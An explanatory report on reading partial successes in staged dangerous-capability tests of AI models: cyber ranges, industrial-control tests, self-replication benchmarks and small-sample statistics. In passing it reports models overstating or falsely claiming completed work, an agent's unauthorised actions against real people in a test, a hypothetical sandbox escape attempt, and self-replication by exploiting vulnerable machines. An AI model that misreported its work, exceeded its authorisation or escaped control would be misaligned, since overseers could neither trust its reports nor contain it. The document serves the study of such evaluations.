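# Interpreting Partial Successes in Staged Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities

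## What is a staged test of a dangerous capability, and what counts as a partial success?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding an untrained person through work with a pathogen. AI developers and government institutes run these evaluations on new models, often before release, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Most run a series of tests in stages, each harder or more realistic than the last. For example, a model may answer written questions about hacking at a low stage and attack a replica of a corporate network at a high one.

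The least ambiguous result is an end-to-end success, in which the model completes every step of a task in one attempt without human help. A partial success is any result short of full, reliable, unaided success under realistic conditions. This includes a model that finished half of an attack and one that finished all of it on a network without defenders.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed using these tests for early warning of abilities that could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes wrote the paper after a few developers and outside testers had begun such work. Developers could not reliably predict which abilities a larger model would acquire, so the paper recommended that they test weaker models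 first, test again at intervals during training, and delay or pause the work if the results were worrying. The tests have to span a wide range of difficulty so that researchers can watch models approach a dangerous level. Partial successes matter because a test on which every model scores nothing until one scores full marks gives no warning. The tests of 2023, which included checks of whether GPT-4 could spread outside its developer's control, are long out of date, but evaluators still use the graded design.

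### Who runs the tests, and why the safeguards come off

Shevlane and colleagues considered testing by the developer essential because its staff know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. They also wanted testing by outside researchers and independent auditors, of whom there were few in 2023. Government institutes have since taken on part of that work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, gets access to models before launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI has voluntary agreements with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Private firms also run tests.

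A released model refuses many harmful requests, and separate filters intercept others. Evaluators often switch these safeguards off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that some companies keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing, at times with extra training in the capability of concern. Testing with refusals in place would understate the danger, because even attackers with modest resources can get round them through cheap retraining or jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training). AISI's *Incident Report* describes similar tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with the open internet available and some safety filters disabled. Results from such tests describe the model but don't show how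 the public product would behave.

Removing refusals is one part of elicitation, in which evaluators use prompts, tools, training and computing budget to draw out a model's best performance. How much effort is enough depends on which attackers the evaluators are worried about, since a state can spend far more than an amateur using public tools and well-known jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve, then adding a margin because users keep finding better techniques after a model's release.

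### From written questions to real systems

In cyber security, the stages have become harder as models have become more capable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the institute's series of tests, which began in 2023 with questions in a chat window. The next stage was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Even the expert-level challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack involves a sequence of dozens of steps across many machines.

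To test the chaining, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. AISI designed its early ranges as sequences of weaknesses. The attacker started with access to the network and faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. A harder stage uses a hardened network, such as Zero Energy, the range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It has stronger security controls, and its builders planted no route to success.

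The most advanced tests target real software and hardware under controlled conditions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports results for an OpenAI model at several levels. The model solved 20 of 22 small, well-defined challenges at least once. On scenarios that require planning and completing a whole attack, its average success rate was 59%. Against real systems, it succeeded on 63% of "Easy" challenges, 39% of "Hard" ones and none in the highest class, "Elite". Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since a single lucky attempt is enough to solve a challenge "at least once", while an average also counts the failed attempts. Still, the model solved nearly all the challenges at the lowest stage and had partial successes at every higher stage except the last.

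Biology tests have similar stages. The first stage tests knowledge, for example with questions on topics that would interest someone planning an attack. The next tests written protocols and laboratory problems. For example, a model might have to work out what went wrong in a virology experiment, and evaluators compare its answers with those of professionals. The last stage is a laboratory trial in which novices attempt harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. One group has the model, and a control group has only ordinary online resources. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with a model's help compared with other resources such as the internet.

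Evaluators start with the lowest stage mainly because it takes less time and money. A computer can mark a question set quickly, while a trial needs volunteers, experts and a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which a developer first compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe. If the new model is plainly weaker, the developer can stop there. If not, it tests for bottlenecks, which are skills that would-be attackers need but lack. It simulates the whole threat only when no bottleneck seems to remain. In practice, the stages often run in parallel.

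The other reason is safety. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread by itself might result in the model spreading, which isn't a risk with questions on a screen.

Low stages also saturate, meaning that models do so well on them that the tests no longer measure differences between models. In April 2026, AISI expected ranges without defences to saturate as models improved, and planned to add monitoring and live incident response.

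Some evaluators grade tasks by length instead of by stage. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Evaluators need to report the success rate with the time horizon, because the same model will have a shorter horizon at 80% than at 50%.

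### Four kinds of partial success

Results fall short in different ways, and each needs its own reading.

- In an unfinished chain of steps, the model gets part of the way and stops: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network by AISI.
- In an unreliable success, the model completes the whole task but only in some attempts: Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10.
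- Some successes come under easier-than-real conditions or by an unintended route: GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 runs, but a setup error had placed it further inside the network than the researchers intended, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reported.
- A contained unsafe act is a harmful or unauthorised action by a model under test that failed, or that something stopped, before it caused serious harm: in July 2026 agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

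One set of attempts can yield several of these at once, as the ten runs of Mythos Preview did.

A partial success is hardest to recognise when the model succeeds under easy conditions, because its score is perfect. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had no security staff, automated incident response or cloud services, and that AISI had turned off a Windows protection for stored credentials for technical reasons. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and is not evidence that a model could evade a competent security team.

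The Jakarta Post quoted AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The two statements are compatible. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' performance on this network, so the result is a floor for attacks of this type from this starting point. It is not a floor for attacks on a monitored network. Biology trials have a comparable weakness, since organisers give volunteers a clear goal, materials and a laboratory, which an attacker would have to find alone.

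### Capability, propensity and barriers

Shevlane and colleagues distinguished a model's capability, or what it can do, from its propensity, or what it is inclined to do. A test result may also inform a judgement about barriers, which are anything that stands between an unsafe act and harm, such as a network restriction, a monitor or a human reviewer.

Most tests bear mainly on one of these. In the Zero Energy runs the evaluators told the models to attack, so success was evidence of capability and very little evidence of propensity. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, concerns a barrier. OpenAI obtained that figure with the safeguards in place, and it has no bearing on what the model could do for someone who got past them. (Refusal is a borderline case, being a trained tendency of the model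 that also works as a barrier against a malicious user.)

An unsafe act during a test can be evidence about a model's capability, its propensity, and the barriers around it. Suppose evaluators give a model a hacking exercise inside a closed test system. Without being told to, the model finds a flaw in the test system itself and tries to contact an outside server, but a firewall drops the connection. Finding the flaw is evidence of a dangerous capability. Trying to leave is evidence of a dangerous propensity, since nobody had authorised it. The blocked connection is some evidence that the barriers work. An evaluator who records only "no harm occurred" leaves out the evidence about capability and propensity.

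The firewall blocked only one attempt by one route, and a more capable model may try others. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a cautious rule that treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. Under that rule, evidence that a barrier works affects how a developer may deploy the model but doesn't change the estimate of its capability.

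### Why a success and a failure do not weigh the same

A model that completes a task can do at least that much. A failure may reflect a lack of ability, but it may also result from a poor prompt, a missing tool, a small computing budget, a refusal, or deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a success as setting a lower bound on capability, without treating a failure as an upper bound.

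In one older set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of memory errors called buffer overflows. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies tools and organises the work, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The original 5% therefore reflected the test set-up as much as the model's ability.

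A case from 2026 gives weaker evidence for the same point. In April, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range that represents industrial control systems. AISI cautioned at the time that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the failure did not necessarily mean that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The April failure was therefore not a lasting limit on Mythos Preview, but because the checkpoint was different, the later result doesn't show whether the April version could have succeeded with more help.

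The lower bound is certain only for the task that the evaluators set. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that scores 60% on a standard set of security questions will probably score about 60% on similar questions, but could perform quite differently in a real attack.

The asymmetry is reversed for barriers, because one breach proves that a gap exists, but even a long series of blocked attempts doesn't prove that the next will fail. Experts at CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the complete attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI.

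Even if failures never set an upper bound on a model's abilities, Barnett and Thiergart think tests can give some reassurance about misuse by people. Evaluators don't need to find the model's limit; they only need to be better than the attackers at drawing out its abilities. That is plausible when the attackers are amateurs, but much less so when the attacker is a state. Barnett and Thiergart don't think tests can give the same reassurance about a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no evaluator had found. Frontier Model Forum is more willing to accept a poor result as reassurance. If novices with a model's help perform well below expert level on a key task, it allows developers to take this as evidence, with margins for error, that the task is still a bottleneck. It also advises caution about negative results, which may reflect a small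 sample or a badly designed trial.

The dispute matters because developers rely on such conclusions in their safety frameworks, the published rules they use to manage severe risks. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Some evaluators also set a lower alert threshold, at which they must act before a model reaches the capability threshold. To proceed without the stronger safeguards, a developer normally needs a rule-out claim, which is a claim that test results show the model to be below the capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI gave up such a claim for the upcoming Astra model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" cyber capabilities at the level its framework calls critical. OpenAI said its tests and experts could no longer support the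 claim that Astra was below that level, but it did not say that Astra had reached it.

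## How much does a half-finished task say about the whole task?

A model that completes half the steps of an attack may be close to completing all of them, or it may have reached a step it can't do at all. An evaluator would worry more about the model that is close, but both can have the same average score. AISI's results on The Last Ones show how hard it is to tell the two cases apart.

The range has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished.

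### What the averages leave out

The ten Mythos Preview runs completed about 220 steps. The three finished runs account for 96 of those, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. That is only about two steps more than the average Opus 4.6 run, so most of the gap between the models comes from the three finished runs.

The average number of steps completed also puts only loose limits on how often a model finishes. On a 32-step task, an average of 16 could mean that every run stopped after step 16, for a completion rate of zero, or that half the runs failed at the first step and the other half finished, for a rate of 50%. The rate can't be higher than 50%, because each finished run adds 32 steps to the total. With an average of 22 steps, the completion rate could be anything from zero to 69%.

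### If every step were equally hard

Getting from an average to a completion rate takes an assumption about where the failures fall. The simplest is that the model succeeds at each step with the same probability p, independently of the other steps, and that its first failure ends the run. It then finishes all 32 steps with probability p^32. Since it completes at least k steps with probability p^k, the average number of completed steps is

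p + p^2 + ... + p^32 = p(1 − p^32) / (1 − p).

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed (of 32) | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95.3% | 16 | 21% |
| 97.6% | 22 | 46% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which corresponds to a success probability per step, p, of about 0.953 and a completion rate of 21%. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which corresponds to a p of about 0.976 and a completion rate of 46%. The average number of steps rises by only 38%, but the failure rate per step falls by about half, from 4.7% to 2.4%, and the completion rate more than doubles.

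On this assumption, a small improvement is enough for a model with a middling average to finish often. Later results fit that pattern. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The failure rate per step only has to fall from 3.7% to 1.6% for the completion rate to rise from 30% to 60%.

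The length of the chain matters as much as the model's reliability. A model with a p of 0.953 finishes a 32-step attack about one time in five, but would finish an attack with five steps of similar difficulty 79% of the time. Some real attacks are that short. AISI described a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user of a shared computing system reach other users' work and data in five chained steps. One frontier model found the route for less than £150 in tokens (the units of text developers charge for). AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

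### Why real steps don't behave this way

The equal-steps calculation predicts completion rates of 21% and 46%, but the observed rates were 0% and 30%. With only ten runs per model, chance could explain the differences. A model with a true completion rate of 21% would fail all ten runs about 9% of the time.

The unfinished runs give another reason for doubt. If Mythos Preview had the same 0.976 chance of completing each step, its unfinished runs would have averaged about 13 steps, but they averaged about 18. Fewer runs also finished than the calculation predicts. Both results would be expected if some of the later steps were harder than the rest, though seven runs are too few to settle the matter.

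A single hard step can make the average number of steps completed a poor guide to how often a model completes the whole attack. Suppose two models each succeed 99% of the time at 31 of the 32 steps and 30% of the time at the remaining one, but a different step is hard for each. Both finish 22% of their runs, because the position of the hard step doesn't affect the completion rate. But if the first model's hard step is the fifth, its average run completes 11 steps, and if the second model's is the thirtieth, its average run completes 26. An evaluator who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that the second model was far more dangerous.

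The calculation also assumes that one failure ends a run. In practice, a model can try something else until its token budget runs out. The Decoder reports that in AISI's chart of steps completed against tokens used, the curves for older models such as GPT-4o flatten out early, while those for the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens. A flat curve suggests that the model has reached a step it can't do however often it tries, while a rising curve suggests that it stopped because it ran out of tokens. A result of sixteen steps is therefore more worrying if the curve was still rising when the run ended.

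Even a flat curve is weak reassurance about the next model. If all the failures come from one missing skill, a model that acquires it could finish the task most of the time, even though earlier models never did.

### An industrial range that stopped short of the industrial part

Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, has 7 steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If those steps were as easy for Mythos Preview as the steps of The Last Ones, the equal-steps calculation would predict success in 84% of attempts. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it. The number of steps is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, and completing half the steps of one range isn't comparable to completing half the steps of another.

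A bottleneck occurs when every run stops at the same place, leaving the later steps untested. This happened in the April runs, which stalled in the ordinary IT sections. An evaluator who recorded "industrial attacks: 0%" would have been scoring steps the model never reached.

The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which proves that it had the industrial skills the range requires. How reliable those skills are depends on where the other seven runs ended. If all seven stalled in the IT sections, the checkpoint succeeded every time it reached the industrial equipment, but if all seven reached that equipment, its success rate there was 30%.

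Later tests by Booz Allen, an American consultancy, produced more direct evidence about industrial skills. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory network that stood in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The testers gave the models the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents. The models met all eight attack objectives, and in the last test one took control of the arm and moved it. At first, one controller rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked the remote start of a motor, but the models often found another method. The rules required a person to approve any physical action. Booz Allen chose the objectives itself, and meeting an objective doesn't show that a model can do so reliably. Even so, the tests covered the kind of skill that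 the April runs of Cooling Tower had not tested.

### Giving partial credit

Evaluators divide a task into checkpoints and give credit for each one the model reaches, because a pass-or-fail score would be the same for a model that stopped at step 31 and one that stopped at step 1.

In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) turned published solutions to ten capture-the-flag challenges of low to moderate difficulty into sequences of checkpoints, one sequence per challenge. Checkpoints included identifying a service, recovering a password and gaining administrator rights. An agent earned a checkpoint by reaching the result, whatever tool it used. After each run, a language model summarised the log, and a separate step judged which checkpoints the agent had reached. The researchers checked these judgements against those of human raters.

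The best of the ten models they tested reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. In preliminary tests, no model had captured the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no difference between them. (The researchers left out models above a price limit, so the 35% doesn't represent the strongest models of 2026.)

The weakness of this method is that it weights every checkpoint equally. Identifying a service adds as much to the score as gaining control of the machine, and because later steps depend on earlier ones, a score of 35% will consist mostly of early steps. Such a score is useful for ranking weak models and tracking progress between models, but it doesn't mean that a model has a 35% chance of completing an attack, or even that it has overcome 35% of the difficulty.

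### Counting only the runs that got there

The bottleneck in Cooling Tower suggests a different way to score. An evaluator can find the first step that requires the skill of interest, count the runs that reach it, and calculate the success rate among those runs alone. Suppose 8 of 20 runs reach the industrial part of a range and 6 of those 8 finish. The model completes 30% of all runs, but 75% of those that reach the industrial part.

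*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls reaching that point "exposure". In the paper's main task, an agent had to find a value in a simulated network, carry out a series of other actions, and then use the value to produce the final result. The task tests whether an agent can retain information during a long job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed, which made it look forgetful. But the checkpoints showed that in many of the failed runs it had never found the value, and that when it did find the value, it usually finished the task.

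To test this explanation, the researchers gave the model a hint in some runs that helped it distinguish two types of network service. In matched runs, they gave it an uninformative message of the same length. The model found the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint, compared with 65.5% of the matched runs. The hint didn't reveal the value or its location, so the large effect is good evidence that the model's trouble was in finding the information.

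Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same messages and test environments. This time the hint made the model less likely to find the value. Finding it also no longer reliably predicted success, because many of the failures now came later in the task. A developer who argues that a model is safe because of a particular bottleneck would have to recheck that argument for each new model, since the bottleneck may be at a different step.

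A conditional success rate can also mislead, because the runs that reach a late step aren't a random sample and may be very few. The environment may have happened to be easier in those runs. Shao and colleagues report the conditional rate alongside an overall rate that includes the runs that failed early. This is sensible because an attacker whose model always fails early can't benefit from its skill at later steps unless someone helps it past the obstacle.

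Evaluators can measure how much that help matters by providing it themselves. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on attacks against real web applications and on attacks that spread through simulated company networks. At the hardest level, a system got only an address to start from. At easier levels, it also got hints. For web tasks, these included which pages had flaws and of what type, and for network tasks, how the network was laid out and which known weaknesses it contained. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks without hints and 33.0% with them. On the network tasks, its score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%.

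So finding the weak point was only part of the difficulty, since the system still failed two-thirds of the web tasks even with the hints. The scores with hints also roughly indicate what the system could do for an attacker who already knows where the weaknesses are.

### Routes that are not on the list

A checkpoint score depends on a list of steps that someone wrote in advance. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose challenges with a single solution so that each list would follow the only path. Real networks usually offer several ways in, and a model may find one that the evaluators didn't know about.

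In tests by Liu and colleagues, the AI systems found flaws that weren't among the 110 the researchers had catalogued, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular open-source program. A scorer who worked only from the catalogue would have given no credit for them. In the extreme case, a model could take over the network by a shortcut that skips most of the checkpoints, and so get a low partial score despite succeeding completely.

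The objection is serious for reassuring conclusions, because "the model can't do step 12" is reassuring only if there is no way around step 12. It matters less for comparisons between models on the same range, as long as they mostly take the expected path. It matters more as ranges become more realistic. AISI's Zero Energy had no planted route from which to write a list of checkpoints, and the institute scored success by whether the model obtained a particular administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. A sound method is to score the final outcome separately from the checkpoints and have someone read the logs of any run that reached the goal without them.

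### When fragments add up

Evaluators normally start every run from scratch. Al-Kaswan and colleagues, for instance, restored the attacking machine to a clean copy and reset the target before each run, so that no run could benefit from an earlier one. That makes the runs comparable, but a real attacker has no reason to start over. If a second run can use the passwords and access that the first one obtained, the two runs together may complete an attack that neither would have completed alone.

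In the equal-steps calculation, a model with a p of 0.953 needs an average of 4.7 attempts to complete 32 steps if it starts over after each failure, and 2.6 if each attempt continues from where the last one stopped.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research institute, report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that one AI model took advantage of progress a different model had made against the same target, which saved time and money. They warn that agents could do the same in real systems where the owner has only partly fixed a flaw or hasn't fully dealt with an earlier break-in. They observed this during other tests, not in a controlled experiment, so it shows that such "piggy-back" attacks can happen but not how often.

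People can also complete a part of the task that the AI can't. The RAND researchers had previously given people the same set of hacking challenges, along with the chatbots of August 2025. Even technically skilled participants almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours, and the researchers found no statistically significant benefit from the AI. In 2026 they gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their prompts and otherwise helped only by working around programs that had stopped responding.

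When a model falls short of completing a task, an evaluator needs to know how many people have the skill to finish it. A run that needs a person to deal with a frozen program isn't strictly an unaided success, but almost anyone can give that help, so the need for it offers very little protection. In the 2025 study, the missing parts required expertise that neither the participants nor their chatbots had, and together they didn't produce a working attack.

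Sometimes the missing part does call for an expert. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses a real campaign in which an AI agent regularly overstated its achievements, claiming access it didn't have and treating public information as an important discovery. Having to check whether the stolen passwords worked and which findings were worth pursuing slowed the human attackers down. A novice might not have been able to tell the real findings from the false ones. A capable group may still find it worthwhile to use an agent that is often wrong, because checking a password takes far less work than stealing it.

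Partial successes from different attempts can't be combined into a complete attack if every available model and person fails at the same step, and more attempts won't help. Progress also has to last from one attempt to the next, and alert defenders may respond to a failed attack by changing passwords and fixing the weakness it exploited. Neither AISI range had active defenders, so the results don't show how much of an attacker's progress would last.

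### Self-replication: good at the parts, unproven on the whole

Self-replication is the clearest case of a capability that evaluators have measured mainly in parts. An AI system self-replicates when it copies itself to other computers and runs there, possibly beyond anyone's control. AISI's *RepliBench* divides the task into four capabilities. The system has to obtain its own weights (the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model), get money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep its access to them without being shut down. AISI built 20 groups of tests for these capabilities, using simulated versions of outside services.

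In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model in the original tests had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9 of the 20. This measure is generous because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, puts the success rate on its self-replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI still considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. AISI also stressed that the improvements had come in controlled, simplified environments.

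A model can succeed at much of a task and still rarely or never complete the whole. If a task needs four capabilities in sequence and a model has an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each, it completes the whole task 13% of the time. If the 60% is instead an average of parts the model always completes and parts it never does, it never completes the whole task. In the original RepliBench tests, models handled the websites of computing providers well but never passed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use.

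The only firm inference AISI draws from these tests is that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own. Success at every component wouldn't prove that it could. Joining the parts is itself a skill, as the gap between average steps completed and finished runs on The Last Ones suggests.

A model that fails one component may still be able to do the whole task, for two reasons. First, some failures aren't evidence of inability. In the RepliBench tests, some models claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. Second, the whole task may not require every component on the list. A model that breaks into other people's computers doesn't need to rent any, so it never faces the identity check.

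In a later experiment, published in May 2026, AI agents broke into computers that had one of four types of security flaw, installed the necessary software, copied model weights across and started working replicas, which went on to attack further machines. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. The experiment combined several steps that AISI had tested separately, so the 2025 judgement that models struggle to get onto new machines no longer holds for machines with these flaws. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model could take its own weights out of a well-guarded company, or keep its copies running once people started looking for them.

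## What do a few successes, or none, in ten attempts show?

The longer a test takes, the fewer times evaluators can run it. AISI gave recent models ten attempts each at The Last Ones, so Claude Mythos Preview's 30% completion rate in April 2026 comes from three completed runs. Ten more runs of the same model might have produced one success or five. The model's true success rate, the share it would complete over unlimited attempts, could be far from 30%.

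### The success rates that fit ten attempts

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For small samples, statisticians often use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which they calculate directly from the probability of each possible number of successes. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of about 7% would have only a 2.5% chance of three or more successes, and a model with a true rate of about 65% would have only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer.

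| Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the April version, but the confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap heavily. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would still appear about a quarter of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower was better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. More attempts narrow the interval slowly, and 30 successes in 100 attempts would still give a range of 21% to 40%.

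One success in ten attempts establishes the capability, but the interval is hardly different from the one for no successes. Ten failures don't rule the capability out, but they make a high success rate very unlikely. A model that succeeded half the time would fail all ten attempts in only about one in a thousand such tests.

### How many failures support a claim of absence?

Repeated failures can support a claim that a model's true success rate is below some level, such as 1%, but they can't prove that it is zero. A model with a true rate of 1% fails each attempt with probability 0.99, so it fails n attempts in a row with probability 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. An evaluator who has seen 299 failures and no successes can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

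The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n failures and no successes, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For ten failures the rule gives 30%, and the exact figure is 26%. (The table gives 31% because its interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while this claim puts the whole 5% at one end.)

The number of attempts needed grows quickly as the rate of concern falls. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that showing a success rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts without a success. Kaur writes about tests for harmful answers, but the arithmetic is the same for dangerous capabilities. A single success raises the number of attempts needed to show a rate below 1% from 299 to 473.

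A model below the limit may still fail the test. If its true rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a success. A test's power is the chance that it will support a true claim. An evaluator who wants more power has to run more attempts and allow a few successes among them.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applies this reasoning to dangerous-capability evaluations. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start with a safety threshold and work out when a given number of successes and attempts is enough to conclude that a model's true success rate is below it. They applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power to support the policy claims that accompanied them. The evaluators in these studies had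 reported that a capability was missing after running too few trials to establish its absence.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once. Suppose a developer tests 20 capabilities and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing each one. If the model is exactly at the threshold on all of them, and the errors are independent, the developer has a 64% chance of making at least one such error. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. For a 1% limit, this raises the requirement from 299 failures to 597 for each capability.

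These numbers all hold only if the attempts are independent. Kaur points out that benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, so a model that fails on one prompt is likely to fail on similar ones. With ten prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, 299 prompts provide about as much information as 157 independent ones. If an expert sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, the whole exchange counts as one attempt.

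A single attempt by a skilled team can provide strong evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a team gets harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable model 10% of the time. A failure is therefore nine times as likely with the acceptable model as with the dangerous one. If each prompt on a fixed list worked on the dangerous model one time in 1,000 and on the acceptable model half as often, about 4,400 prompts would all have to fail to provide the same evidence. To know how good a team is, evaluators have to try its methods on a model they already know has the capability. Kaur finds that developers often have such models but almost never publish the results.

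### Free retries and alarms

Whether a 30% success rate is high or low depends on what happens after a failure. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail as often as they like without anyone noticing. If attempts are independent, a model with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7^10).

On a well-monitored network, the first failure may raise an alarm and end the attack. The chance of success is then 30%, however many attempts the attacker had planned. Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. If each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the attack, and the model succeeds at each attempt with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

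p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

| Success rate per attempt | Ten free attempts | Unlimited attempts, each failure has a 10% chance of ending the attack | Unlimited attempts, each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 2% |
| 7% | 52% | 43% | 13% |
| 30% | 97% | 81% | 46% |
| 65% | over 99% | 95% | 79% |

Even fairly poor detection protects well against a model that rarely succeeds, because the attack will probably end before an attempt works. It protects much less against a model that succeeds in most attempts. AISI's ranges didn't penalize models for setting off alerts, so their success rates can be used as p in the formula, but they don't help estimate d.

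Free retries also explain why evaluators care about success rates as low as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, but an evaluator who stops after ten attempts on the same model will probably see no successes.

The assumption of independence matters here too. A 30% average over many targets could mean that the model has a 30% chance against each one, or that it always beats 30% of them and never beats the rest. In the second case, retrying after a failure against the same target is useless, but an attacker who doesn't care which organisation they break into can try another.

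When retries cost money but carry no risk, a low success rate mainly makes the attack more expensive. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run cost about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, a success costs about $33 on average at a 30% success rate and $1,000 at a 1% success rate, and many attackers could afford either.

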